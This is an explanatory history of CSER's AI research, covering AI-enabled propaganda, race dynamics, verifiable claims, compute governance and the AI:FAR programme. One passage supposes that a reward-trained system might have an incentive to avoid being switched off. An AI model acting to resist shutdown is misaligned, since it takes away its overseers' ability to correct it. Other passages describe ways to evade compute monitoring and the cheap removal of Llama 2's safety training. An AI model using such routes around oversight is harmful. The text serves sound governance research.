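An epidemic on the scale of WannaLaugh does not seem to have happened. In November 2026 Britain's cyber chief expected AI attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, perhaps including AI-powered ransomware, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical* (2026). However, one detail of the story was shrewd, because by late 2026 American policymakers were worried about outages that seemed to come partly from a rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

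### Propaganda, fake video and robots

The report's political forecasts have a mixed record. The most successful is its forecast of realistic fake video. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake report from the national broadcaster showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race, according to the newsletter Disconnect. The video fits the forecast, but Connolly still won, so this case does not show that such forgeries decide elections.

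Brundage and colleagues also expected crowds of automated accounts and propaganda tailored to each reader. OpenAI found more old-fashioned methods when it investigated two influence campaigns in 2026. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to produce false leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. But local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced much of the centre's published research.

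The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, but few people seem to have read them. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI compared the campaigns and found that false stories in established outlets reached more people than fake accounts did.

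AI saved these propagandists some labour, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted, but they still needed editors and other people to reach an audience. The evidence is limited because OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products. It would not see propagandists running a downloaded model on their own computers, and their campaigns might look quite different.

The same cases suggest that Brundage and colleagues were right to doubt that central access would be enough by itself. OpenAI could ban the propagandists because they could only use ChatGPT through OpenAI, but they had already evaded its ban on users in Russia by disguising their location. Nobody can cut off a hacker who has downloaded a model, and others buy access from illegal resellers.

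The physical forecasts are much harder to score. Militant groups were already attacking with drones in 2018, using human pilots, so later drone attacks confirm the forecast only if AI did some of the piloting. In another story, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a German ministry and detonates it when it recognises the finance minister. Brundage and colleagues offered this as an illustration and gave no probability, so they would not be wrong if it never happened.

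Most of the forecasts also applied only if nobody built adequate defences. If an attack never comes, the danger may have been exaggerated, or people may have listened to the warning.

### The rhetoric of an AI race

Brundage and colleagues left out unintended harm, such as harm from competing groups neglecting safety to get ahead. They called such dangers "real, important, and urgent" but outside the report's scope. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already written about them with Stephen Cave of CFI.

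In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the growing habit of describing AI development as a race, sometimes a military one. They accepted that the language had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they thought that both a race and talk of one could be dangerous because they might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely.

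The talk matters because people act on what they believe about their rivals. Two companies might each plan to test a new system for six months. If one hears that the other is about to launch, it might cut its testing to two months. Even if the rumour is false, the other company now sees a competitor hurrying and does the same. Both have acted understandably, but they release systems they have barely tested. Governments can fall into the same pattern with weapons.

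Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what AI researchers could do about this, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. One objection is that changing the description does not remove the competition. A company that would lose its investors by coming second has a reason to hurry, however the situation is described. Their argument is strongest where the facts are unclear, because a government that does not know what its rival is doing has to rely more on the prevailing story.

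Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. Paul Scharre, one of the malicious use report's 26 authors, similarly argued in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the story of an AI arms race misrepresented the risks and created new ones.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), written with four colleagues, including researchers in China. They argued that much of the mistrust between East Asia and the West came from misunderstanding, and that countries could cooperate on practical matters without first agreeing on values. By 2025, people were talking about a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous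 Fiction* (2025), he argued that the evidence for such a race was weak and that believing in it could help bring it about.

### A turn towards governance and security

In 2016 the centre's only researcher with AI as a main subject was a decision theorist. The questions in these two works called for different skills. Deciding whether to publish a dangerous result, or how to stop two governments from rushing because they fear each other, requires knowledge of law, institutions and security as well as AI. The centre had more people with that kind of background than it had machine-learning engineers.

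Avin, Beard and Belfield also worked on the malicious use report, although they were not among the centre's AI specialists and had been hired for other work. In this case the centre's breadth seems to have helped its AI work, because a study of misuse could draw on biology's long experience with dual-use research and on the study of other risks.

The two works probably reflected the change as well as helping to cause it. The 2015 grant had already covered policy research, but through the report the centre's staff gained contacts at OpenAI and in the security field, work to present to governments, and a list of open questions. These included whether anyone could monitor the hardware that AI depends on, and whether security features could be built into chips. Brundage, Avin and Belfield took up some of these questions in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which examined how an AI developer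 could prove to a suspicious rival that it was keeping its promises.

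## Verifiable claims and computing power as tools of AI governance

Customers, regulators and rivals need to know whether an AI developer keeps its promises. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues looked for ways for outsiders to check developers' claims.

Their report has 59 authors and grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Avin and Belfield were two of the five equal lead authors, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also contributed. All three listed both the centre and CFI as their employers.

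By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but such principles are not binding and are often so vague that it is hard to tell whether anyone has broken them. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that people who fly trust the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than an aircraft manufacturer's publicity about safety. For AI, they proposed "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test against evidence. For example, a specialist can test the claim "This app never sends your photographs to our servers" by monitoring what the app sends, while "We respect your privacy" is much harder to test.

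### Ten ways to check a claim

Brundage and colleagues recommended ten mechanisms, each aimed at a particular obstacle:

| Kind | Mechanism | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party audits | Outsiders can't see confidential records |
| Institutional | Red teaming | Developers overlook ways to attack or misuse their own systems |
| Institutional | Rewards for finding bias and safety flaws | Outside experts have little incentive to look for them |
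| Institutional | Sharing reports of incidents | A company that admits a failure harms its own reputation |
| Software | Audit trails | Nobody can retrace how a system was built and used |
| Software | Interpretability research | Nobody can see why a system produced a given answer |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Training can expose personal data |
| Hardware | Secure chips | Specialised AI chips lack protections found on ordinary ones |
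| Hardware | Precise measurement of compute | Developers count it in different ways |
| Hardware | Compute for academics | Universities can't afford to test the largest systems |

An audit helps when the evidence for a claim is confidential. Suppose a company says that its diagnostic software works equally well for men and women. It can't publish the patient records, but it can show them to an auditor, who checks the test results and publishes a verdict. The auditor could be a public body with the power to punish, a separate government agency or a private firm. A company could also audit itself and publish some of the results, although this gives outsiders the least assurance.

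An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues hoped that concern for their reputation would keep auditors honest, as it partly does in accounting. They also discussed a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the level of safety it wants and private regulators compete to achieve it. But nobody had yet established good methods for auditing AI, and they recommended only that interested groups set up a task force to study audits and how to fund them.

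Auditors also need good records. An audit trail is a log of what developers and their system did, starting from the design stage. If a driverless car hits a cyclist at night, for example, an investigator could use the trail to identify the software version and check whether any of the tests it had passed covered cyclists at night. The nuclear industry and others already had a detailed standard for such records, but AI had none. Brundage and colleagues wanted standards bodies to write one and publish it free of charge.

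The hardware proposals were less mature. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps data safe even from someone who has broken into the rest of it. In one experiment, training an image-recognition system inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with 12.3 minutes outside it, and accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent. These differences are modest, but the experiment used an ordinary processor. Brundage and colleagues wanted similar protection on specialised AI chips, where it might one day guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip.

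Measuring compute can help an auditor notice missing information. If a company has far more computing power than its declared projects would use, the auditor can ask what the rest was used for. The report recommended a trial in which one or more AI companies would account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project. It did not recommend requiring this of every company, because the work would be expensive and might not produce comparable figures.

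A serious limitation of this approach is that developers choose their own claims. A company could prove that it protects its users' privacy while saying nothing about whether its system could help someone make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would also have to align companies' incentives with the public interest.

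### The shorter version in *Science*

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) condensed the report for the journal *Science*. It left out the three hardware mechanisms and organised the other seven by who would use them. Red teams, audit trails, interpretability and privacy techniques improve what happens inside a company. Audits, rewards and incident reports give outsiders a reason to examine the company and tell users what they find. Many people refused a loan by an AI system would understand that it had failed an audit, though few would read its audit trail.

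The paper also updated the evidence. In July 2021 Twitter had offered rewards to researchers who found bias in the software it used to crop images. A public database of AI incidents had grown enough for researchers to sort more than 100 cases by type of failure. Avin and colleagues explained that companies might still not report their accidents, because each would benefit from reading about the others' but would suffer by reporting its own. They suggested letting companies report anonymously to a trusted third party until the law required disclosure.

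They concentrated on whether developers' systems and procedures were reliable, and mostly set aside developers' motives. This made the subject manageable but left out the competitive pressure that worried Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which can affect even a competent company with excellent records.

The Isaac Newton Trust and Templeton funded Avin's work on the paper. Neither had funded the centre specifically to study AI, so some of the money for its broader work supported research on AI governance.

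### Why compute is easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) covers hardware in much greater depth. Belfield was the third of its 19 authors and one of its three contacts, but he was listed under CFI. Avin, the sixteenth author, was the only one listed under the centre. Most of the other leading authors worked for OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

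AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Once someone has published an algorithm, anybody can copy it at almost no cost, and the original owner can't take it back. A chip is a physical object, and while one company is using its full capacity nobody else can. Sastry and colleagues argued that four properties make compute easier to govern:

- Large clusters are detectable. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to conceal.
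- Owners can exclude people from using the chips, whether by refusing to sell them or by cutting off a cloud customer.
- Inspectors can count the chips and measure what they can do.
- The supply chain is concentrated. A single company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

Nvidia then had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Its control of that market is weakening. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's rival TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. But TSMC makes those chips as well as Nvidia's, so manufacturing is still a good point for governments to intervene.

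The 2024 paper groups the possible uses of compute under visibility, allocation and enforcement. Its authors disagreed about which of them would be desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Cloud companies could report customers who rent very large amounts of compute, and an international registry could track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. Inspectors might learn something about a cluster's purpose from its traffic without reading private data, because a cluster serving customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one training a model mostly reads data stored nearby.

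Governments can also influence AI by changing who gets compute. They could subsidise work on defences against cyberattacks, or pool their money to build a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. A bolder suggestion was a "compute reserve" to slow progress when necessary. If a company ordered 10,000 chips, for example, it might receive 5,000 immediately while the reserve held the rest for at least six months. Sastry and colleagues warned that the reserve would give its managers extraordinary power.

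The enforcement ideas were mostly speculative. Manufacturers could limit the connections between chips so that nobody could assemble a huge cluster without permission. Chips could carry a digital licence that a regulator had to renew, and slow down or stop if it expired. Several parties could each hold part of the key needed to start a very large training run, just as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to unlock them.

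### Estimating a training run

Existing laws use compute more simply, by setting a threshold for the number of operations, or basic calculations, used to train a model. A regulator can estimate this number from the model or the hardware.

For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

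6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training, as Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. This model would exceed that threshold by 80 per cent but reach less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold that American rules have used.

The regulator can now check the developer's figures against its hardware. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. If the developer has 20,000 of them and achieves 40 per cent of that speed, its cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the declared run should take about 26 days. If electricity records show that the cluster was busy for 60 days, it could have performed about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in the other 34, enough to train a bigger model than the one declared. There may be an innocent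 explanation, such as failed experiments, but the regulator can ask the developer how it used the extra time.

Both methods have large margins of error. The first leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The second depends on the number format, because the same chip can perform about twice as many operations with less precise numbers. A company close to a threshold would have a strong interest in how the regulator counted.

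*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to decide which developers must notify the government and have their models examined more closely. Crossing a threshold does not show that a model is dangerous, so the closer examination determines what safeguards it needs.

### The risks the authors admitted

Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute governance could do harm as well as good. Monitoring could expose private information and trade secrets, and a database of the world's most powerful clusters would attract spies. An authoritarian government could use its control of chips to suppress opponents. If chips had a remote off switch, hackers might learn to use it. To limit these dangers, the paper recommended leaving personal computers and other small-scale computing alone, building in privacy protections, and regularly reviewing which chips the rules should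 cover.

Some dangerous systems also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. An American executive order of October 2023 therefore set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences and 10²⁶ for others. People can also cheaply alter a large model that someone else has trained. With $200 and a single chip, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters anyone could download.

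The most basic difficulty is that algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

Sastry and colleagues replied that existing abilities would become cheap to reproduce, but the most capable models would still need enormous amounts of compute as long as extra compute kept improving models. Regulators could therefore watch the few companies building those models and use the time before others caught up to prepare defences.

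### The Claude models of 2026

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in ability.

This is much less compute than the trends in the 2024 paper would suggest. The paper puts the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at roughly 10²⁵ operations, and reports that the compute used for notable models was doubling about every six months. Six doublings would have taken a leading model to about 6 × 10²⁶ by March 2026. Anthropic had expected to scale up faster. In early 2025 it said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger (statement reproduced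 in Willison 2025).

Kaplan's figures are also evidence against the simplest proposal for visibility, which was to estimate companies' abilities from public information about their compute. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. A regulator relying on their estimates would have misclassified some models, so there is a good case for requiring companies to report their compute use.

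The implications for international agreements are more worrying. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news bad for plans that rely on monitoring every large cluster. On the assumptions used above, about 8,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, drawing about 10 megawatts, while 10²⁵ operations would need only 800 chips and about 1 megawatt. An inspector could easily miss a cluster of that size among ordinary data centres. Another forum member replied that Kaplan had referred only to "most" models, and that Anthropic's largest may have used more.

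That reply is right, but it doesn't refute the weaker form of the 2024 argument, that the very best models may still take the most compute. But a 10²⁶ threshold is a poor filter if models that advance the frontier can fall below it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made this point when the figures came out. Anthropic had supported the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, even though McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

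Lowering the threshold creates the opposite problem of covering too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators would have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt more of the efficient models. Anthropic's proposal partly avoids this trade-off by applying only to large developers, but it would miss a small company that found a much better algorithm.

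Measuring a company's total compute may work better than measuring the compute used in one training run. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use it to find algorithms that let later models be trained with less. A single efficient run could be the result of thousands of compute-heavy experiments. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to making models more capable. They thought the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but estimated that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

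In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so monitoring only those companies would probably miss most of it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. These limits would cover efficient models that fall below a compute threshold. But a company could make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining loss. Outsiders would also need a way to check the reported loss, which is harder than counting chips.

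### What became law or practice

Several of the proposals had some counterpart in law or company practice by late 2026:

| Proposal | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Outside audits | The EU's AI Act requires independent assessment of some high-risk systems; Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators |
| Audit trails | The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs |
| Incident reports | The AI Act and SB 53 require developers to report certain serious incidents |
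| Compute thresholds | 10²⁵ operations in the AI Act and 10²⁶ in SB 53 |
| Measurement of compute | Anthropic has published figures on how it divides its compute |
| Compute for academics | The United States began a national programme to share computing resources with researchers |

The last two company entries come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The outside evaluators would come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. This goes further than most of the audits that Brundage and colleagues described, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably withdraw it.

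An executive order introduced the first American threshold four months before the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, so the paper cannot have inspired it. The paper discussed the order as existing policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That May, the US Commerce Department announced that it would also rescind the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that used 10²⁶ operations to define controlled models.

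The case that the 2020 report influenced policy is slightly stronger, because it appeared a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Avin and colleagues noted that the proposal included audit trails, incident sharing and third-party auditors, but they did not say their work was the reason. The Commission could have borrowed these methods from aviation or finance, which had used similar ones for decades, so the timing does not establish influence.

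The new laws also have not solved the problem that the 2020 report described. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that people in the market still cannot distinguish responsible AI from AI that only appears responsible, so the market does not reward responsible AI. It proposes connecting existing instruments to produce a single signal that outsiders can verify.

Amodei (2026), the head of a leading AI company, now supports outside checks. His principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* include testing, auditing, and evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had asked only for a task force to look into audits.

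## The joint AI programme and where its researchers went

By 2020 Avin, Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh all worked for both the centre and CFI. From about that time, much of the centre's AI research came from AI:FAR, its joint programme with CFI. By January 2025 three of the programme's leading researchers had left the centre's staff. Some of the work they took with them continues in Cambridge.

### A programme shared by two centres

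AI:FAR has no clear launch date. Ó hÉigeartaigh took charge of it when he first stepped down from running the centre, in 2019 or 2020. That year its researchers were studying AI benchmarks, the use of AI against Covid-19 and responsible practice in companies, according to AI:FAR's *Research themes*. Its publication lists include earlier work, such as the 2018 report on malicious use, which its members probably wrote before the programme had a name.

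The reason for setting up AI:FAR also has to be inferred. The centre studied catastrophes and CFI studied AI, so both had an interest in catastrophes that AI might cause, and several people already worked for both. AI:FAR's stated aim is to shape the long-term effects of AI so that they are "safe and beneficial for humanity". A single programme could also apply for grants and approach governments more easily than two small teams with overlapping members.

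The programme has three main themes: foresight, safety and security, and governance. Its governance researchers studied other subjects besides audits and compute. Belfield and Shin Shin Hua, for example, looked at whether competition law would stop AI companies from cooperating on safety, since an agreement between rivals to delay a product can look like a cartel. Matthijs Maas studied technologies that societies had chosen not to develop, and what people who want to restrain AI might learn from them.

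Jess Whittlestone, a behavioural scientist with a degree in mathematics and philosophy, was AI:FAR's deputy director. The programme also drew on the centre's specialists in other risks. In 2020 Sundaram, the synthetic biologist, wrote an article with Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Asaf Tzachor on the ethical problems of rushing AI into use during the pandemic.

Little is public about the programme's funding. The Future of Life Institute funded a project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Nesta, a British innovation charity, supported one on how people view software that claims to recognise emotions. Templeton and the Isaac Newton Trust paid for some of Avin's time.

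### The project on kinds of AGI

The centre appears to have kept working on technical questions alongside its governance papers. A grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for "Paradigms of AGI and their Associated Risks", which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes as a project of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Researchers asked what safety problems might appear as AI systems became more capable and more general.

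The distinction between paradigms matters because a danger may arise in one way of building AI but not in another. A system that learns by trial and reward may have an incentive to avoid being switched off, because it earns no reward while it is off. A system that only sorts photographs has no such incentive, but it may fail badly on a kind of photograph that was missing from its training data. If nobody knows which approach will lead to AGI, safety researchers who study only one may prepare for the wrong dangers.

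*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020) compares the literature on AI safety with the literature on AI in general. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist from Valencia, wrote it with Avin, Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh and another colleague. They separated AI techniques from the kinds of system developers build, and found that safety research clustered around a few paradigms and did too little to anticipate new ones. The warning was useful in 2020, when general-purpose language models, now AI:FAR's focus, were still new.

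### Capability, generality and control

Hernández-Orallo and John Burden thought people often conflated several questions by dividing AI into "narrow" systems, which do one thing, and "general" ones, which could be dangerous. The centre introduced Burden as a research associate in its *Meet the Researcher* (2020). He had a background in computer science, was finishing a doctorate at York, and studied how to evaluate the capability and generality of AI systems.

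The pair's *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists among the programme's noteworthy papers, treats capability, generality and control as three separate quantities that a system can have in different degrees. Capability is roughly how much a system can do. Generality is how evenly it copes with different tasks up to a given difficulty. Control here means the AI's power over its surroundings, not people's power over the AI.

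An invented test shows the difference. It has 50 language tasks and 50 spatial tasks, with five of each kind at each of ten levels of difficulty. Three systems take it, and a warehouse then puts them to work:

| System | Language tasks solved | Spatial tasks solved | Total | Orders it can place without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to level 5 (25) | All up to level 5 (25) | 50 | None |
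| B | All up to level 10 (50) | None (0) | 50 | None |
| C | All up to level 5 (25) | All up to level 5 (25) | 50 | Up to £1 million a day |

All three solve 50 tasks, so they are equally capable on this test, but A is more general than B. One way to measure generality is to take the highest level each system reaches in each subject. A reaches level 5 in both, while B reaches level 10 in language and 0 in spatial tasks, so both average 5. The standard deviation of these levels is 0 for A and 5 for B, and a smaller spread means more generality. Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues developed a similar metric in *General intelligence disentangled* (2021) and applied it to people, other animals and machines.

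C has the same abilities as A, but a mistake by C could cost the warehouse a million pounds in a day. The company could remove most of that danger by requiring a manager's approval, without reducing C's abilities. A regulator who looked only at test scores would treat A and C alike.

The numbers depend heavily on the test. B would look perfect if the test contained only language tasks. Somebody also has to decide how difficult each task is, and tasks that are hard for people may be easy for a machine. Control is even harder to measure outside a simple setting. Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrated their measures with basic agents in a toy environment, where a researcher can see everything an agent affects. If a chatbot persuaded a minister to change a policy, a list of its permissions would not show that effect.

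Later work also took account of the user. In *Your Prompt is My Command* (2023), Schellaert, Burden and colleagues argued that a system instructed in words is only as general for each person as it is useful for that person's tasks and way of asking. Two people could therefore get very different value from the same model. This is a sensible correction for everyday use, but it makes a single safety rating harder to justify.

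### Predicting failure

Users also can't tell from an average score when a system will go wrong. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou, Burden, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that being able to anticipate a system's performance and safety should take priority over raising its performance.

Suppose a hospital wants software to sort 1,000 scans. The first program gets 900 right, but its 100 mistakes follow no pattern, so a doctor who wants to catch them has to check all 1,000. The second gets only 800 right, but a separate tool can tell in advance which 200 it will get wrong. The doctor reads those 200 and leaves the other 800 to the program, so the less accurate program saves more work.

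Real predictions are never this good, and even a small error could matter a lot. If the tool missed ten of the bad scans, ten patients would get a wrong result that nobody had checked. A predictor that learned from a system's past behaviour may also be unreliable after an update, or when people start using the system for something new. Still, the approach requires something that an engineer can test, unlike many safety proposals.

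Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, went further and called the usual methods of testing AI fundamentally inadequate. He wanted evaluators to learn from the cognitive sciences, which have long compared the intelligence of different species. When a crow solves a puzzle, for example, a psychologist will change the puzzle to find out whether the bird understood it or had learned a trick. AI developers who report a high score on a fixed set of questions often haven't made a similar check.

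In 2025, Burden, Tešić and colleagues surveyed the field in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* and found that groups with different aims were working in isolation, using conflicting terms and overlooking one another's results. The paper used "paradigms" for ways of testing AI, where earlier work had used the word for ways of building it.

This work is technical, so the centre's AI research did not turn into governance alone. Burden and his colleagues measured AI systems and studied how to measure them better, but mostly did not design safer ones. Their research is also useful in governance, because the effectiveness of a law requiring safety assessments depends on the quality of the available tests.

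### Playing out the future

AI:FAR's themes overlap, since *Futures and foresight* also includes the generality metric paper and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the other foresight work was less technical. Whittlestone and Carla Zoe Cremer, who later wrote *Democratising Risk* with Kemp, proposed asking experts which advances would have to come before AI transformed society, and mapping how those advances depend on one another. An advance that many others depend on would be a good "canary", or early warning. Their paper won a prize at a 2020 workshop that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to organise.

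In *Exploring artificial intelligence futures*, a survey of ways to think about the future of AI, Avin accepted that nothing can reliably predict it. Some methods can still help people consider more possibilities and give them a common language for discussing them. Avin thought realistic role-plays were among the most promising of these methods and that researchers had neglected them.

With Ross Gruetzemacher and others, Avin developed a game, later called Intelligence Rising, in which participants play leaders of governments and AI companies. They decide which technologies to pursue and how to deal with their rivals, and facilitators work out the consequences. For instance, two governments might agree to inspect each other's largest projects. If a company's model is then stolen, each government has to decide quickly, and with poor information, whether the other was responsible and whether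 to keep the agreement.

The game is meant to train people who develop or regulate AI to notice strategic mistakes they could still avoid, and to help researchers explore futures they might not have thought of. Someone who has read that competition can undermine safety may understand it differently after cutting a safety budget to beat another team. Players also learn that decisions that make sense separately can combine badly.

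Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them, and cybersecurity was repeatedly crucial.

These results are weak evidence about what real governments would do, and the case for using the game as training is stronger than the case for using it as a forecast. The designers chose the rules, and a game that rewards speed will produce races. Participants know that nobody will die if they take risks, and they may have come because they already worried about AI. The review also relied on the facilitators' experience, which is a good source of ideas but can't reliably show whether players made better decisions afterwards.

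AI:FAR's expectations have also changed. An older description of its safety research put many of AI's most transformative effects "decades in the future". Its newer page on foresight says that AI systems can already help with some AI research, and that future possibilities may become urgent quite quickly.

### Where five researchers went

In January 2025 CSER listed Ó hÉigeartaigh, Burden and Whittlestone among its alumni, though their departures were quite different. Avin and Belfield were still on the staff.

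| Researcher | Change | When | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jess Whittlestone | Left Cambridge for a think tank | March 2022 | Head of AI policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience (undated) |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Left the centre's staff but stayed at CFI | Between mid-2023 and January 2025 | Associate director and programme director, CFI (May 2026) |
| John Burden | Left the centre's staff but stayed at CFI | Probably between July 2024 and January 2025 | Programme co-director, CFI (February 2026) |
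| Shahar Avin | Secondment to the UK government | From 2024; end date unknown | Assistant research professor at the centre (May 2026) |
| Haydn Belfield | Unclear | After January 2025, if he left | On the centre's staff (January 2025) |

Ó hÉigeartaigh's move is hard to date because he had belonged to both centres for years. When Connelly became director of CSER in July 2023, the centre said that Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay. Eighteen months later, he had left its staff and was directing AI:FAR. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* lists only his CFI posts. The Centre for Science and Policy's page *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* also lists him as a research affiliate of CSER, so he may keep an informal connection.

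Burden's July 2024 paper lists him at both CSER and CFI, and his February 2025 paper lists him only at CFI, which helps to date his move. But a February 2026 copy of the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's page *John Burden* still describes him as working on a project called Solid Foundations at CSER. The simplest explanation is that his biography was out of date, though he could have kept a small role.

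Belfield's affiliation is the hardest to determine. He was both a research fellow at CFI and a member of the centre's staff. The University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield*, apparently from about 2023, lists CFI as his department, though most of the text covers his work at the centre. He was also studying for a doctorate in international relations, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield*.

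In May 2026 the staff list on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page included Avin, with a post at the centre, but not Belfield or Burden. Belfield's absence suggests that he had left. However, another Cambridge page had described Burden as a CFI programme co-director only three months earlier, so either he had also left or the list was incomplete.

### Does AI:FAR still belong to both?

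The programme still describes itself as a collaboration between CSER and CFI and displays both logos. Its website has been updated recently enough to list a paper from October 2024. In practice, CFI now seems to be the senior partner. It employs the programme's director, and Avin is the only one of the five researchers who clearly still had a post at CSER in 2026.

The technical research has shifted even further. Hernández-Orallo was once mainly based in Valencia, holding a senior fellowship at CFI alongside a professorship in Spain. Hernández-Orallo now says in *José Hernández-Orallo* that the Spanish post is on partial leave and that the main job is director of research at CFI. Burden is also at CFI, so both researchers who wrote the paper on capability, generality and control are now there.

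Outside work has also come to be credited to CFI. In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hernández-Orallo and their colleague Lorenzo Pacchiardi joined the panel of 60 independent experts that advises the European Union on its AI Act, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced all three as members of CFI. They serve for two years. The panel covers the risks of general-purpose models, a subject AI:FAR had been studying. The panel's members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, and on whether AI might soon improve itself.

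### Why they moved

Two of the three people on the alumni list, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden, moved within Cambridge, so the university kept their research. The evidence is firmest for these two moves. CSER and CFI both belong to ITH, so little may have changed for them beyond which centre employed them. Burden also had a good scientific reason to be at CFI, where he could work with Hernández-Orallo and help to run a programme on kinds of intelligence.

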